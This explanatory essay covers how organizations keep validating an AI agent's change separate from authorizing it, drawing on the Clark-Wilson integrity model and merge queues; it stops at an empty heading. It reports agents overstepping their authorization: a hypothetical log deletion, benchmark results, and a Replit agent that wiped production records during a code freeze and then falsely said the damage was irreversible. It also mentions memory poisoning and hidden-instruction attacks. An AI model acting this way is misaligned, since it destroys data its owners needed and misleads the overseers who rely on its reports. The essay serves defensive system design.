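# Separating validation from authorization when AI agents change production systems

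## What validation and authorization are

Validation and authorization are two steps that a change to a computer system can go through before it takes effect. Validation uses tests, policy checks, proofs or review to establish that the change meets stated criteria. Authorization is the decision to let the change take effect, made by someone entitled to make it. A senior engineer who reads a colleague's change, sees that the tests have passed and clicks "approve" does some of both at once, so the difference is easy to miss.

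The difference between validation and authorization starts to matter in practice with AI agents, which are AI models that take actions with tools, such as editing files, running commands or calling a cloud service. Some agents work on production systems, the live systems that customers or the public depend on. Such an agent can write a change, run every test on it and put it into effect within minutes, with no person involved between steps. An organization that runs agents this way has to decide whether passing the tests also counts as permission and, if it doesn't, where the permission comes from.

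GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, reports in its annual *Octoverse* (2026) that more than 40% of the pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) opened in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. That came to 110 million pull requests in one month. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, notes that the figure counts pull requests, not lines of code, and that GitHub considers it a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects. Amplifying (2026), which keeps an index of coding agents, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests on GitHub and found visible signs of an agent on 17.8% of them. That sample excludes private projects and misses agents that leave no public trace, so the two figures may well be compatible. Neither measures how many of the changes a person approved.

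### One change in four steps

Suppose a company keeps its web service's logs, which record who signed in, what they did and what broke, for 90 days. An engineer tells an agent to cut the storage bill. The agent finds that logs take up much of the space and changes the retention period in the settings file from 90 days to 7.

So far the agent has only made a proposal. It edited a copy of the file and opened a pull request, which asks to merge the edit into the shared main version of the code. GitHub's user guide page *Pull requests* describes what the engineer then sees: one tab with the altered lines, another with the results of automated tests, and a separate status box with whatever still blocks the merge, including missing approvals. Organizations can let many people and programs make proposals, because a proposal by itself doesn't change the live service.

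The next step is validation, much of which consists of automated tests, small programs that run the software under fixed conditions and compare the result with the expected one. For the log change, one test might load the settings file and confirm that the service starts. Another might confirm that the retention period is a whole number greater than zero. Both pass, and a cost estimate shows the bill falling as the engineer wanted. NIST's *attribute validation*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards agency, defines validation as confirming, through objective evidence, that something fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. Someone has to have written those requirements down, and nobody had written that the logs must reach back 90 days, since nobody expected anyone to change the retention period. A person, a test program or another AI model can carry out validation, and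 the result of a test doesn't depend on the job title of whoever runs it.

Authorization depends on who gives it. The security team may need two-month-old logs to trace a break-in that it discovers late, and the legal department may have promised a customer to keep them. Only the people responsible for those needs, or someone above them, are entitled to decide that the company can do without the older logs, and none of them did so here. The engineer asked for lower costs, but that request did not authorize the log change. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agent systems, lists as a common misunderstanding the belief that approving a goal also approves any reasonable way of reaching it. Under the lecturer's rule, an approval covers one exact effect on one exact state of the system, with the targets and values spelled out. The approval lapses if any of these change or when it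 expires, which is after 15 minutes in the lecture's sample code.

On many projects, a human reviewer validates and authorizes a change with a single button. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists passing tests and an approving review from another collaborator as common conditions for a merge. The record shows the same green tick whether the reviewer looked for mistakes, decided that the company wants the change, or did both.

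The last step is application. Once someone has merged the change, deployment installs the new version on the production system. The executor is the person or program that applies the change using credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens by which a system recognizes who may act on it. An executor needs no judgment, so it can be a short script. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design for infrastructure that AI models help to run, uses this to separate judging a change from applying it. The models that judge a change hold no credentials for applying it, and every change has to pass through one gate that holds them. GitHub offers a simpler arrangement, in which a project can require a named person or team to approve a deployment. An optional setting, described in GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, stops whoever started the deployment from approving it. According to GitHub's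 *Review deployments*, the deployment program gets access to the stored credentials only after the approval.

When the new setting goes live, the storage service deletes every log entry older than seven days. Eighty-three days of records disappear, and changing the number back to 90 does not restore them. The UT Austin lecture sorts an agent's actions by their consequences and by whether anyone can undo them. Under that scheme, edits to a working copy need no approval, while deleting data needs two people, or an emergency override with strict logging and a review afterwards. The log change fits both categories, because the file edit is easy to undo but deploying it deletes data. A control that covers only the agent's edits to its working copy will therefore miss the deletion.

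### Valid without permission, permitted without being valid

The log change was valid by every criterion anyone had set. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do what they were asked but also do something they had no permission to do. They collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping a user's instructions, expanded these into 286 runnable tasks, and gave every task to four models under a range of settings, for 6,864 runs in all. For each task, they defined separately what counted as finishing it and which actions the user had not permitted. They deliberately left those actions technically possible. They note that an agent's ability to delete the files in a workspace does not give it permission to delete them.

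Agents overstepped in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of the 6,327 runs in which they completed the task. Completing the task was therefore practically no indication of whether the agent had stayed within bounds, and this is the result that bears on the log example. More reasoning did not help (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). On matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the agent's surroundings (17.6%). The overall rate is a poor guide to everyday work, because all the tasks were derived from cases in which an agent had already gone wrong. Completing a task is also a lower bar than passing a serious set of tests.

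A change can also be fully authorized but wrong. Suppose the heads of security and legal agree to keep logs for 30 days, review the exact file, and approve it. Neither notices that the setting is in hours, so the change will delete all logs older than 30 hours. A test that compared the setting with the agreed period would have caught the error, but a third approval probably would not have.

Government security rules treat validation and authorization as distinct duties. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, part of the controls for cloud services that US agencies use, has separate controls for approving or disapproving changes, testing and validating them, and restricting who has the access to make them. Requirements vary by a service's class. Only services in Class D, which has the most controls, must use software to block every change until the designated approvals arrive. Another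 control in the catalogue requires two authorizations for a change, a form of separation of duty (dividing a task so that no single party can complete it alone), but FedRAMP doesn't include it in the baseline for any class.

### Approving a change, approving a class of changes, and holding the keys

NIST records two meanings of "authorization". It can mean the access privileges of a user or program, or an official decision by a senior person that explicitly accepts a risk. An agent with a production password is authorized in the first sense but may not be in the second.

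The UT Austin lecture illustrates the gap with an incident from July 2025, when SaaStr, a community for business-software founders, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. The agent had been told repeatedly to observe a code freeze, meaning it should make no changes. On the ninth day it ran a database command that erased live records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, then falsely reported that nobody could undo the damage. A single credential gave access to both the development and production databases, so the agent's instructions were the only safeguard for the live data.

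A person with the right to decide can approve changes one at a time or give standing authorization, which approves a defined class of changes in advance. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), for example, describes a working system for running scientific computations with agents. The agent may edit files inside the user's workflow and data folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because an edit to its own settings could widen its permissions. It must also ask before every workflow submission, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

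Standing authorization can be very loose. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write rules that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026, and many of the rules allowed practically any command.

A company that lets an agent deploy whatever passes the tests has also issued a standing authorization, for the class "changes that pass". On this view, every organization authorizes changes, and some authorize very broad classes of them. It is then useful to check whether the person who approved the class intended everything in it and had the authority to approve it. A head of engineering can reasonably let any change to a web page's layout go live if it passes the tests. But she probably never meant to include changes to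 the legal department's records, and she may not have had the authority to approve them.

### The case on each side

The obvious reason to treat passing tests as permission is speed. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), which evaluates automated approval on 10,000 requests, leaves human approval out of its timing comparison because it takes minutes and would be far longer than every other delay. Minutes matter when a fault has taken customers offline, and an agent working overnight may wait until morning for approval. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode, in which a program rather than the user approves each command, ship about 25% more pull requests, though people who chose that mode may differ from other users in other ways.

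Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and in a study with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% caught a plainly dangerous command. A human approval that is nearly always granted adds little beyond delay and someone to blame. Engineers might do more good by spending the same hours on better tests. After losing its logs, for example, the company could prevent a repeat by adding a check that rejects any retention period under 90 days.

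But the company adds the check only after it has lost the logs. Tests cover only what someone thought to specify, and an agent searching for savings can easily find an option that nobody considered. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark has the same limit. It detects only the overstepping actions listed in advance for each task, and they acknowledge that agents may have taken others that went uncounted. If a missing test lets through a reversible change, the company can roll it back, but it can't recover deleted logs. The new check also records a decision, since the number 90 is there because someone with the authority to choose it did. The method therefore works only for questions that people have already decided.

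Separating validation from authorization guarantees little if the wrong person approves the change, or if the right person sees a description that doesn't make its effect clear. A reviewer who sees "90" replaced by "7" in a list of forty edits will probably approve it, but the head of security might refuse if asked whether to permanently delete all logs older than a week. In the runs by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped 14.0% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model and type of task, though agents may be more likely to ask when the boundary is easy to see. Anthropic, whose figures provide the best case for automatic approval, still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The log change might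 not have looked high-stakes, however, because it altered only one number in a settings file.

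## The Clark-Wilson integrity model

Businesses have long had rules about who may change important records. In April 1987, David Clark, a researcher at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney adapted those rules to computers in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Under their nine rules, now known as the Clark-Wilson model, people can change a company's important data only through approved programs, and no one person controls a whole transaction. That October, 38 security specialists met for three days in Massachusetts to test the model. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) contains the results and the original paper.

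The model is relevant to AI agents because it covers who may approve a program and who may then run it, and both decisions come up whenever an agent changes a production system.

### Integrity before secrecy

In 1987 the leading standard for secure computers was the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", which set out how to keep classified information from people without clearance. On a computer built to that standard, each file's label and each user's clearance determine which files the user can read and write. A user with permission to write to a file can put anything in it.

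Clark and Wilson argued that companies and armies mostly face different dangers. Both need secrecy and correct data, but for the programs that track a company's assets, preventing fraud and error usually comes first. A rival who reads a firm's ledger may learn something useful, but a clerk who can alter it can steal from the firm and hide the theft. These programs therefore need controls on how people change data, including people who are authorized to change it.

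Accountants had two such controls before computers existed. One, the well-formed transaction, limits people to changes that keep the records consistent. Bookkeepers wrote in ink and corrected a mistake by adding an entry, so an erasure was a sign of fraud. In double-entry bookkeeping, a clerk who pays a supplier $500 takes $500 off the cash account and $500 off accounts payable, which records what the firm owes. If the clerk makes only one of the entries, the books don't balance and a later check reveals the error.

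The other control is separation of duty. A firm splits a task such as buying supplies among several employees, so that a dishonest employee needs an accomplice and colleagues may notice each other's mistakes.

### Data, procedures and nine rules

Clark and Wilson described a computer system in four terms:

- Constrained data items are the data that the rules protect, such as account balances.
- Unconstrained data items are all other data, including whatever a user has just typed in.
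- Transformation procedures are programs that take the constrained data from one valid state to another, such as a program that records a payment in both accounts.
- Integrity verification procedures check that all the constrained data is valid at the moment they run, much as an accountant balances the books.

Clark and Wilson divided the rules into those that people have to certify (C1 to C5) and those that the computer enforces (E1 to E4). They used "certify" to mean establishing that a program works correctly, by any method acceptable in the circumstances.

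| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| C1 | Integrity verification procedures must correctly establish that all constrained data is valid when they run. |
| C2 | Someone must certify that each transformation procedure turns valid data into valid data, and must list the data it may change. |
| C3 | The permissions listed under E2 must keep duties separate. |
| C4 | Every transformation procedure must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did. |
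| C5 | A transformation procedure that takes in unconstrained data must convert it to valid constrained data or reject it, whatever the input. |
| E1 | Only certified transformation procedures may change constrained data, and only the items on their lists. |
| E2 | The system must keep a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and must block everything else. |
| E3 | The system must authenticate every user who tries to run a transformation procedure. |
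| E4 | Only someone entitled to certify a procedure may change the permission lists for it, and that person may not run it. |

The model differs most from the Orange Book in E2. A payroll clerk gets permission to run one program, "record hours", on the time sheets of one department, rather than permission to write to the time sheets directly. She can't change them in any other way. Her entry on the list is a standing authorization, since nobody approves each set of hours individually. The entry is also separate from the program's certificate, so an employee without an entry can't run "record hours" even if the program is flawless.

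### Why the data should stay valid

Clark and Wilson argue by induction that these rules protect the data. An integrity verification procedure confirms that the data starts in a valid state. C2 requires someone to certify that every transformation procedure takes any valid state to another valid state, and E1 ensures that only these procedures change the data. The data is therefore still valid after the first procedure runs, after the second, and after any number of them.

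The argument also requires the procedures to run one at a time, or at least to give the same result as if they had, because the data may be invalid while a procedure is halfway through. The paper states this condition in a footnote. Suppose a cash account holds $1,000 and two payment programs, for $100 and $300, both read that balance. The first writes back $900, and then the second writes back $700. The firm has paid out $400, but the account shows only $300 gone. Each program would have been correct if run alone. Two code changes can conflict in a similar way if each passes its tests against the same older version of a program.

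The proof needs a check only at the start, and none if the system starts out empty, since it then has no wrong data. Clark and Wilson wanted repeated checks anyway. In their reply to the workshop, they conceded that they included the checks because nobody should fully trust the other rules, just as firms balance their books every year despite good controls. The workshop's auditing group added that data becomes more doubtful the longer it goes unchecked. It suggested stamping the data with the date of each check and reporting any check that doesn't happen on time.

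Another group, whose report Earl Boebert of Honeywell wrote, doubted that anyone could complete the induction for a real system, because so much depends on what "valid" means. If it means only that the books balance, a user can corrupt the accounts at will through transactions that all preserve validity, as long as each false entry has a matching one. Stricter conditions may hold for the data each procedure handles but fail for the whole system. The group challenged Clark and Wilson to put even a trivial system through a theorem prover.

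The log change from the previous section shows how little a weak definition guarantees. Its tests accepted any whole number of days above zero. By induction, no sequence of changes that pass them can set the retention period to zero or to a word, but 7 days is as valid as 90 under these tests.

### Balanced books and missing goods

Clark and Wilson distinguished internal consistency, where records agree with each other, from external consistency, where records agree with the world. A program can check internal consistency by itself, but it usually can't check external consistency because it can't observe what the records describe, such as the stock in a warehouse.

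Clark and Wilson divide an example purchase into four steps: authorizing the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorizing payment. An employee who can do all four could order $5,000 worth of paper from a company he made up, record a delivery, enter an invoice and approve the payment. The accounts would balance, with $5,000 less cash and $5,000 more paper, and every transaction would be well formed, even though no paper had arrived.

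If a different person performs each step, the warehouse clerk won't record a delivery that never came, and the payment stops without any program having to detect the fraud. The firm relies on what the clerk saw at the loading dock, which the buyer's entries can't change. An occasional stock count helps for the same reason. The workshop's group on correspondence with reality, with Wilson as its reporter, wanted C1 to state explicitly that checking an inventory system can include counting what is in the bins.

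Automated tests of a code change mostly check internal consistency. Unlike a lawyer, they can't compare a new retention period with a promise that exists only in a customer's contract.

Wilson's group considered separation weak when two people do exactly the same thing, such as two typists entering the same figures, and much stronger when people reach the same result by different, independent routes. By that standard, rerunning the same tests on a second machine adds little to a code review, while asking the security team which logs it used in its last investigation could add a lot.

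### Who certifies and who runs

Clark and Wilson wrote that perhaps the most basic rule of separation of duty is that anyone allowed to create or certify a well-formed transaction must not be allowed to execute it, at least on production data. A programmer who could do both could write a payment program that diverts a cent from every payment to his own account, and then run it. The rule requires at least two people to act before a new kind of transaction can run on the company's records.

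A programmer could get around this by adding himself to the list of people allowed to run the program. E4 prevents that by letting only someone entitled to certify the program change the lists, and by barring that person from running it. Clark and Wilson considered this link critical because it makes the result of certification determine what the computer will run.

E4 also shows that the model doesn't assign validation and authorization to different people. The certifier establishes that a program is correct and then permits its use by changing the list, but can't run it. Tests serve as evidence for the certifier. A program that has passed all of them still can't run until someone with the right to certify it has changed the list.

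IBM had run a system much like this for two decades. William Murray, a colleague of Wilson's at Ernst & Whinney, described IBM's Advanced Administrative System, begun in 1966, which handled hundreds of thousands of business transactions a day. Programmers could change programs only on a separate system with test data. When a manager registered a new user on the live system, the software looked up the person's job code in the payroll file and refused to register programmers. An exception needed written authorization from the director of information systems, and even then the programmer could not run any program he had been responsible for. Before a program went live, its developer, owner and maintainer all had to certify it.

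The developer's signature on that list points to a gap in the basic rule. Clark and Wilson barred a program's author and its certifier from running it, but their wording doesn't stop the author from also certifying it. That may have mattered less in 1987, because a clerk still had to run the program and might notice something odd. Modern code usually starts handling customers' data as soon as someone deploys it, with no clerk involved. An organization that wants a second person to look at an agent's code must therefore have that person certify the code before deployment. Some banking rules now legally require such a separation.

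Theodore Lee of Trusted Information Systems proposed tighter wording for the workshop. In his version, no user may authorize the installation or modification of a transaction that he can run himself, that he isn't competent to understand, or that lies outside his jurisdiction. The jurisdiction requirement would have stopped the engineer in the log example from approving the deletion alone, however well she understood the settings file.

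*L3M* (2026), a software environment for running AI agents, applies the separation by barring any party that can author an effect from also authorizing it. An agent may edit a Makefile, a file of build commands, but only a human can approve it. The approval is tied to a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact bytes that the human read, so any later edit cancels the approval. An agent with permission to build a program needs a separate permission to run it. An agent can pass permissions on to agents that it creates but can never grant any to itself, and a computer-checked proof backs this last guarantee.

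Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, arrive at a rule much like E4 for dataspaces, which are networks where companies share data under contracts that software enforces. An agent may draft a policy that will bind agents like itself, but whoever publishes it must present a human reviewer's approval, which agents cannot produce. They consider publication the dangerous step because a draft has no effect until the software enforces it.

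### An agent's change as data or as a program

Clark and Wilson wrote about ledgers, so applying their rules to an agent means deciding whether the agent's change is data that a certified program takes in or is itself a new program. The model requires a fresh decision only for a new program.

If the agent's edit is treated as data, it is unconstrained data, like a figure that a clerk types in. The deployment pipeline, the chain of programs that tests a change and installs it, is the transformation procedure, and the production settings are the constrained data. Someone has certified the pipeline, and an entry under E2 lets the agent run it on those settings. Nobody needs to approve the individual edit, because approval took place when someone certified the pipeline and gave the agent its entry.

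This arrangement is attractive for a company with thousands of small changes, but C5 requires the pipeline to handle every possible input correctly, either by producing a valid result or by rejecting the change. A pipeline that accepts any positive retention period fails this test and should not be certified for that setting. If the heads of security and legal agree that any period from 90 to 365 days is acceptable, and the pipeline rejects everything else, the agent can change the period from 90 to 120 days on its own.

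Suppose the agent rewrites the job that deletes old logs. The rewritten job is a new transformation procedure, so C2 requires a certificate for it. The old version's certificate doesn't carry over, since Clark and Wilson expected programs to be recertified after every change. Under E4, the agent can't put its own code on the list of permitted procedures and then run it. Someone else has to certify the new job, and that person must be entitled to decide what happens to the logs.

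The criterion is whether a person could have accepted in advance every change the pipeline will let through. File type is a poor guide, because changing one number in a settings file can delete more data than a hundred lines of new code can.

| Agent's change | How the model treats it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A price or retention period within an agreed range | Data | A certified pipeline and an E2 entry for the agent |
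| New wording on a help page that can't contain code | Data | The same |
| A retention period outside the agreed range | Invalid data | Rejection by the pipeline |
| Code that calculates bills or deletes records | New procedure | Certification by someone else |
| A one-off command on the live database | New procedure that runs once | Certification before it runs |
| A new version of an outside software library | New procedure | Certification by someone else |
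| The tests, the agreed range or the pipeline | New version of the certified procedure | Fresh certification of the pipeline |
| The list of who may run what | Change to permissions | A decision by the certifier, under E4 |

The last two rows matter most for agents that write code, because many projects keep their tests and deployment settings alongside their code. Suppose an agent lowers the minimum retention period from 90 days to 7, then changes the retention setting to 7. The two edits look alike, but the setting is data and the minimum is part of the procedure that checks it. If the agent may edit both, certifying the pipeline no longer ensures that the setting is valid.

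Lee and Lee found that such edits can be hard to spot. They tested 90 single changes to a data-sharing agreement, each against 344,512 access requests. Six left the policy text alone and only reclassified a data field, for instance as less sensitive. All six changed who could get access, but a program that screened changes by comparing policy text missed them. Lee and Lee recommend treating classifications as part of the policy and reviewing changes to them the same way.

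Boebert's group raised the related difficulty that the number of approvals required can depend on the data. A firm may require one signature on checks below $1,000 and two above. Someone who sets up a pipeline for agents also has to build in such thresholds and decide who may change them.

The workshop discussed both ways of treating a code change. The identity group treated a software update as a transaction on constrained data called "the operating software". It warned that such updates bypass the controls that the computer enforces on ordinary transactions, so they need more human care and a separation of duties. The auditing group suggested that a new program starts as unconstrained data, which a trusted promotion procedure could then admit to production.

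The auditing group's idea seems to treat every code change as data, which could remove the need for fresh approval only if the promotion procedure rejected every bad program that anyone could submit, as C5 would require. Ordinary tests can't ensure this because they try only some of the inputs a program may meet. A pipeline that accepts only code with a computer-checked proof comes closer, but the proof covers only the properties that someone chose to include. The auditing group itself called the division of duties over promotion a critical part of the whole model.

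### What the workshop disputed, and what agents change

By the end of the workshop, most participants agreed that the model was a useful first approximation and that many of its rules captured a real sense of integrity. Boebert's group considered the enforcement rules a solved problem, because several existing or planned secure systems could implement them, but found the certification rules much harder. The auditing group proposed dropping C3, E1 and E4 as special cases of E2. At the final session the organizers allowed only negative comments, and even a cautious statement that the model was a coherent foundation was dropped. Clark and Wilson accepted that "framework" might describe their work better than "model".

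Clark and Wilson considered certification the weakest part of their model because people have to do it largely by hand, make mistakes, and must repeat it whenever a program changes. They therefore wanted to move as much of the work as possible from certification to enforcement. Murray describes a successful case in the IBM system. Auditors had complained that too many employees held combinations of permissions that nobody should have, such as both creating and approving the same payment. No manager could keep track of all the conflicts. IBM asked the owners of each application to list the transactions that conflicted with theirs, and the software warned managers who tried to grant a forbidden pair. When later audits still found too many exceptions, IBM changed the warning to a block that only security administrators could override.

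Automatic checks can also miss errors. Boebert's group pointed out that people would probably write an integrity verification procedure from the same specification as the program it checks. Most specification errors are omissions, and the check will miss whatever the programmer forgot. *CONTINUITY* (2026), a system for combining security controls on AI agents, has the same limit. If a trusted validator's result is wrong, the system will still enforce it, and a human can still approve a misleading request.

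Human certifiers also have limited time. Lee and Lee assume that their reviewers are honest but have limited attention. In their simulations, a central office needed one reviewer for every 20 to 138 participating organizations, depending on how many drafts the agents submitted. They did not measure whether the reviewers would catch a bad draft. A company that treats every agent-written change as a new program is likely to get either a long queue or hasty approvals. That is a strong practical reason to define narrow classes of change that a certified pipeline can handle alone, and to keep reviewers for the rest.

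Separation of duty also fails if the people involved collude. Clark and Wilson noted that auditors normally assume there has been no collusion when they certify accounts. They admitted that this sounds risky but reported that the method works very well in practice. A firm can strengthen it by choosing the people for each transaction at random, so that a would-be thief can't know whom to recruit. Wilson's group also recommended giving the steps to people with conflicting motives. A computer can ensure that different accounts perform the steps, but it can't determine whether their owners' motives conflict.

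AI reviewers with similar training can make the same mistake without colluding. Some designers try to enforce independence. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), which names Clark and Wilson's separation of duty as an ancestor, addresses false information that an attacker plants in an agent's stored notes. Under its rules, a note can influence actions only when at least two independent sources support it. The sources must use separately authenticated channels or belong to different administrative domains, so two accounts with different names don't automatically qualify. This keeps one attacker from posing as two sources, but two honest sources can still repeat the same error.

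The model assumes that every user is a person, which is its hardest assumption to carry over to AI agents. Clark and Wilson made the assumption explicit: "It is people who commit fraud, not processes or principals." (A principal is an identity that the computer recognizes, such as a user account.) They worried that a computer can't tell whether two accounts belong to the same person. Murray had seen this problem arise at IBM without any bad intent. When an employee's job required two permissions that the software would not combine, managers gave the employee a second account, and the control stopped working.

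It is normal for an agent to have a second account, because a company can start a hundred copies of one model and give each its own account. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) argues that older access models, including Clark-Wilson, assume human users, fixed resources and clear trust boundaries, and that none of these assumptions holds when agents delegate work to other agents. An E2 entry names a user, a procedure and some data. If an engineer asks one agent to fix a fault and that agent hands the database work to another, the company has to decide whose name goes in the entry, and whether the second agent has the engineer's permissions, the first agent's or only its own.

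Lee and Lee treat the agent that drafts a policy and the agents bound by it as one party, even when different companies run them. They assume that an attacker could control any of these agents, for example by hiding instructions in the data that the drafting agent reads. On that reasoning, a company that has one copy of a model write a change and another copy certify it meets E4 in form only. *L3M* lets one model judge a risky action that another proposes, but the judging model has no tools and can't carry out the action itself, which keeps certifying separate from running. The judging model may still miss the same errors as the other model, so a certifier with different information, such as the lawyer who knows the contract's terms, gives the company more protection.

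## Merge queues: testing again before a change lands

Clark and Wilson's proof holds only if procedures run one at a time, or give the same result as if they had. But on a software team, dozens of people and agents may edit the same code at once, each testing against the version that was newest when their work began. A merge queue is a program that restores order by taking approved changes in turn, testing each one together with the latest main version and the changes ahead of it, and merging it only if the tests pass.

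### Correct apart, broken together

Suppose the log service from the earlier example has a function called `remove_logs`. An engineer renames it `delete_logs` and updates every line that uses it. Meanwhile an agent, working from last week's version, writes a monthly cleanup job that calls `remove_logs`. Both pull requests pass every test, because nothing in the engineer's version uses the old name and the function still has that name in the agent's version. Once both have merged, the cleanup job fails because it calls a function that no longer exists.

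Programmers call this a semantic conflict. Git, the program that most projects use to store versions of their code, reports a textual conflict when two changes edit the same lines, or when one deletes a file that the other edits. Here the edits are in different places, so Git combines them without a warning. A careful reviewer of either pull request would find no mistake in it. The tests were also right when they ran, but the first merge turned the second change's result into a stale check, one that no longer holds when someone relies on it. (Checks go stale outside code merging too, as in the AWS outage of October 2025.)

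The risk grows with the number of changes that land first. Suppose each of them has a 0.5% chance of conflicting with a change that is waiting. The waiting change then has a 99.5% chance of being compatible with any one of them. If the conflicts are independent, its chance of breaking after 50 others have landed is:

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.778 = 0.222, or about 22%

Foster (2024), in *Not Rocket Science*, uses the same formula with a 1% chance per change and gets 6.8% for a change that waits while seven others merge. He writes for Graphite, which sells a merge queue, and both percentages are illustrative assumptions.

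In *Keeping Master Green at Scale*, Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues (2019) studied nine months of changes to Uber's Android and iOS apps. They counted a real conflict only if the last change worked alone, the earlier ones worked without it, and all of them together failed. The chance of a real conflict was 5% with two changes under way in the same part of the code, and 40% with sixteen. The formula would give 54% for a change with fifteen others ahead of it at 5% each, so it overstates the risk here, but the measured risk is still high.

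Updating a branch every morning doesn't solve the problem either. At Uber, changes that were one to ten hours behind the main version had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking it. In one week before the company introduced its queue, the main version of the iOS app built and passed its tests only 52% of the time. These figures are several years old and come from human programmers at one company, but *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that conflicts were still frequent in Uber's repositories in the first half of 2024.

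Agents add more simultaneous work. Xu and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found agent-written pull requests that were open at the same time in 40.2% of the 2,807 repositories they examined. The pull requests in these overlapping pairs made up 79.4% of all the agents' pull requests. 41.7% of pairs from different agents had a textual conflict, but such pairs were only 0.5% of the overlaps. *AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset of merge conflicts in agents' pull requests, shows that larger pull requests conflict more often. Both works count conflicts that Git reports, so they don't show how often two agents' changes merge cleanly and then fail together, which is what a merge queue is meant to catch.

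### The "not rocket science" rule

The practice goes back to about 2001, when Graydon Hoare worked at Cygnus, by then part of the software company Red Hat. His team was spread over several time zones, and any bug that reached the shared code caused serious trouble. With his colleague Ben Elliston and others, he set up scheduled scripts and a small database of test results. Engineers could commit anything to one repository, and the scripts copied it to a second repository only if it passed the tests. Customers took their code from the second one. Elliston said the idea was "not rocket science", and Hoare named the rule after that remark. *Not Rocket Science Rule*, which Hoare wrote as graydon2 (2014), gives the rule as "automatically maintain a repository of code that always passes all the tests".

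Hoare expected every sensible company to adopt it. Instead he saw teams accept code first and test it afterwards, or test each change in isolation and then combine them with no guarantee that the combination worked. In 2013, as technical lead of the Rust programming language, he wrote a small script called Bors to enforce the rule. It works in four steps:

1. A reviewer approves a pull request.
2. Bors builds a temporary version of the code that consists of the latest main version plus the approved change.
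3. Bors runs the tests on that temporary version.
4. If they pass, Bors makes the temporary version the new main version. If they fail, it discards the temporary version and posts the failures on the pull request.

In the renaming example, suppose the engineer's change lands first. Bors then combines the agent's cleanup job with code in which `remove_logs` no longer exists, and any test that runs the job will fail. The main version stays intact, and the agent has to correct its call. If no test runs the job, and the language doesn't check function names before the program starts, Bors will merge the broken combination.

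In step 4, the version that lands is the one Bors tested. Nothing rebuilds it between the test and the landing, so the test result cannot go stale in that time.

Larger companies built their own versions during the 2010s. According to Foster, GitLab introduced "merge trains" in 2020 and GitHub released its merge queue to all users in 2023, after its own engineers had run into trouble at around 60 pull requests a day. They had been shipping changes in groups of up to 15, and a developer could wait more than eight hours and then have a change removed from the group because it conflicted with another. Google's engineers instead merge after a short set of tests, and a system called TAP runs the longer tests afterwards, in batches. A marker shows the latest version that has passed everything, and most engineers work from there. Google therefore tolerates a main version that is sometimes broken,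 as long as nobody has to build on it.

### Testing many changes at once

A queue that tests one change at a time is slow. If each test takes 15 minutes, it can merge 32 changes in an eight-hour day. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues calculate that with a thousand changes a day, each taking 30 minutes, the last one would wait more than 20 days. At Jane Street, a trading firm that built its own queue, full builds took two hours or more, and a change sometimes needed 24 hours to get through.

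Speculative testing shortens the wait by starting to test each change before the tests of earlier changes finish. Suppose changes A, B and C are waiting. The queue can test A, A+B and A+B+C at the same time. If all three pass, all three changes can merge after one round of tests. If A fails, the results for A+B and A+B+C are useless because both combinations include A, which won't merge. The queue must then test B and B+C instead.

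It could also test every possible combination from the start, so that the right result is always ready. For three changes that means seven builds, of which the queue will use only three. For *n* changes it means 2ⁿ − 1 builds, or 1,023 for ten changes. Uber's queue, SubmitQueue, estimates which builds it is most likely to need. Suppose A and B each have a 90% chance of passing alone and a 5% chance of conflicting with each other. The queue needs the A+B result only if A passes, so the probability is 0.9. It needs A+B+C only if A passes and B then passes on top of A:

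0.9 × (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.765

The build of B alone has only a 10% chance of being useful, so it can wait until a machine is free. SubmitQueue gets its probabilities from a statistical model trained on past changes, based partly on how many early tests passed and who wrote the code. It also works out which parts of the program each change affects, so a correction to a help file doesn't wait behind a new feature in the app. Juloori and colleagues note that the GitHub and GitLab queues test each change only on the assumption that the earlier ones will succeed, so a failure near the front badly delays everything behind it.

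SubmitQueue can also let a small change, B, merge before a slower change, A, that is ahead of it in the queue. B can merge first if it passes both with and without A, because the queue has then already tested the code that will exist if A lands later. Juloori and colleagues report that in July 2024 Uber began to predict how long each build would take and to skip builds it was unlikely to need. In the repository that used the most computing time, the average number of builds per change then fell from 3.39 to 1.85. The 95th-percentile wait fell from about 34 minutes to 19.

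Batching uses fewer machines. The queue combines several changes, tests them once and merges them all if they pass. When a batch fails, the queue has to split it to find the change that caused the failure. If each change has a 98% chance of passing, a batch of ten passes 82% of the time and a batch of fifty only 36%. Batching also weakens the guarantee. A batch can pass because its second change repairs a fault in its first, so the intermediate versions may never have worked. An engineer who later rolls back to one of them may bring back a bug.

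### What the queue leaves undecided

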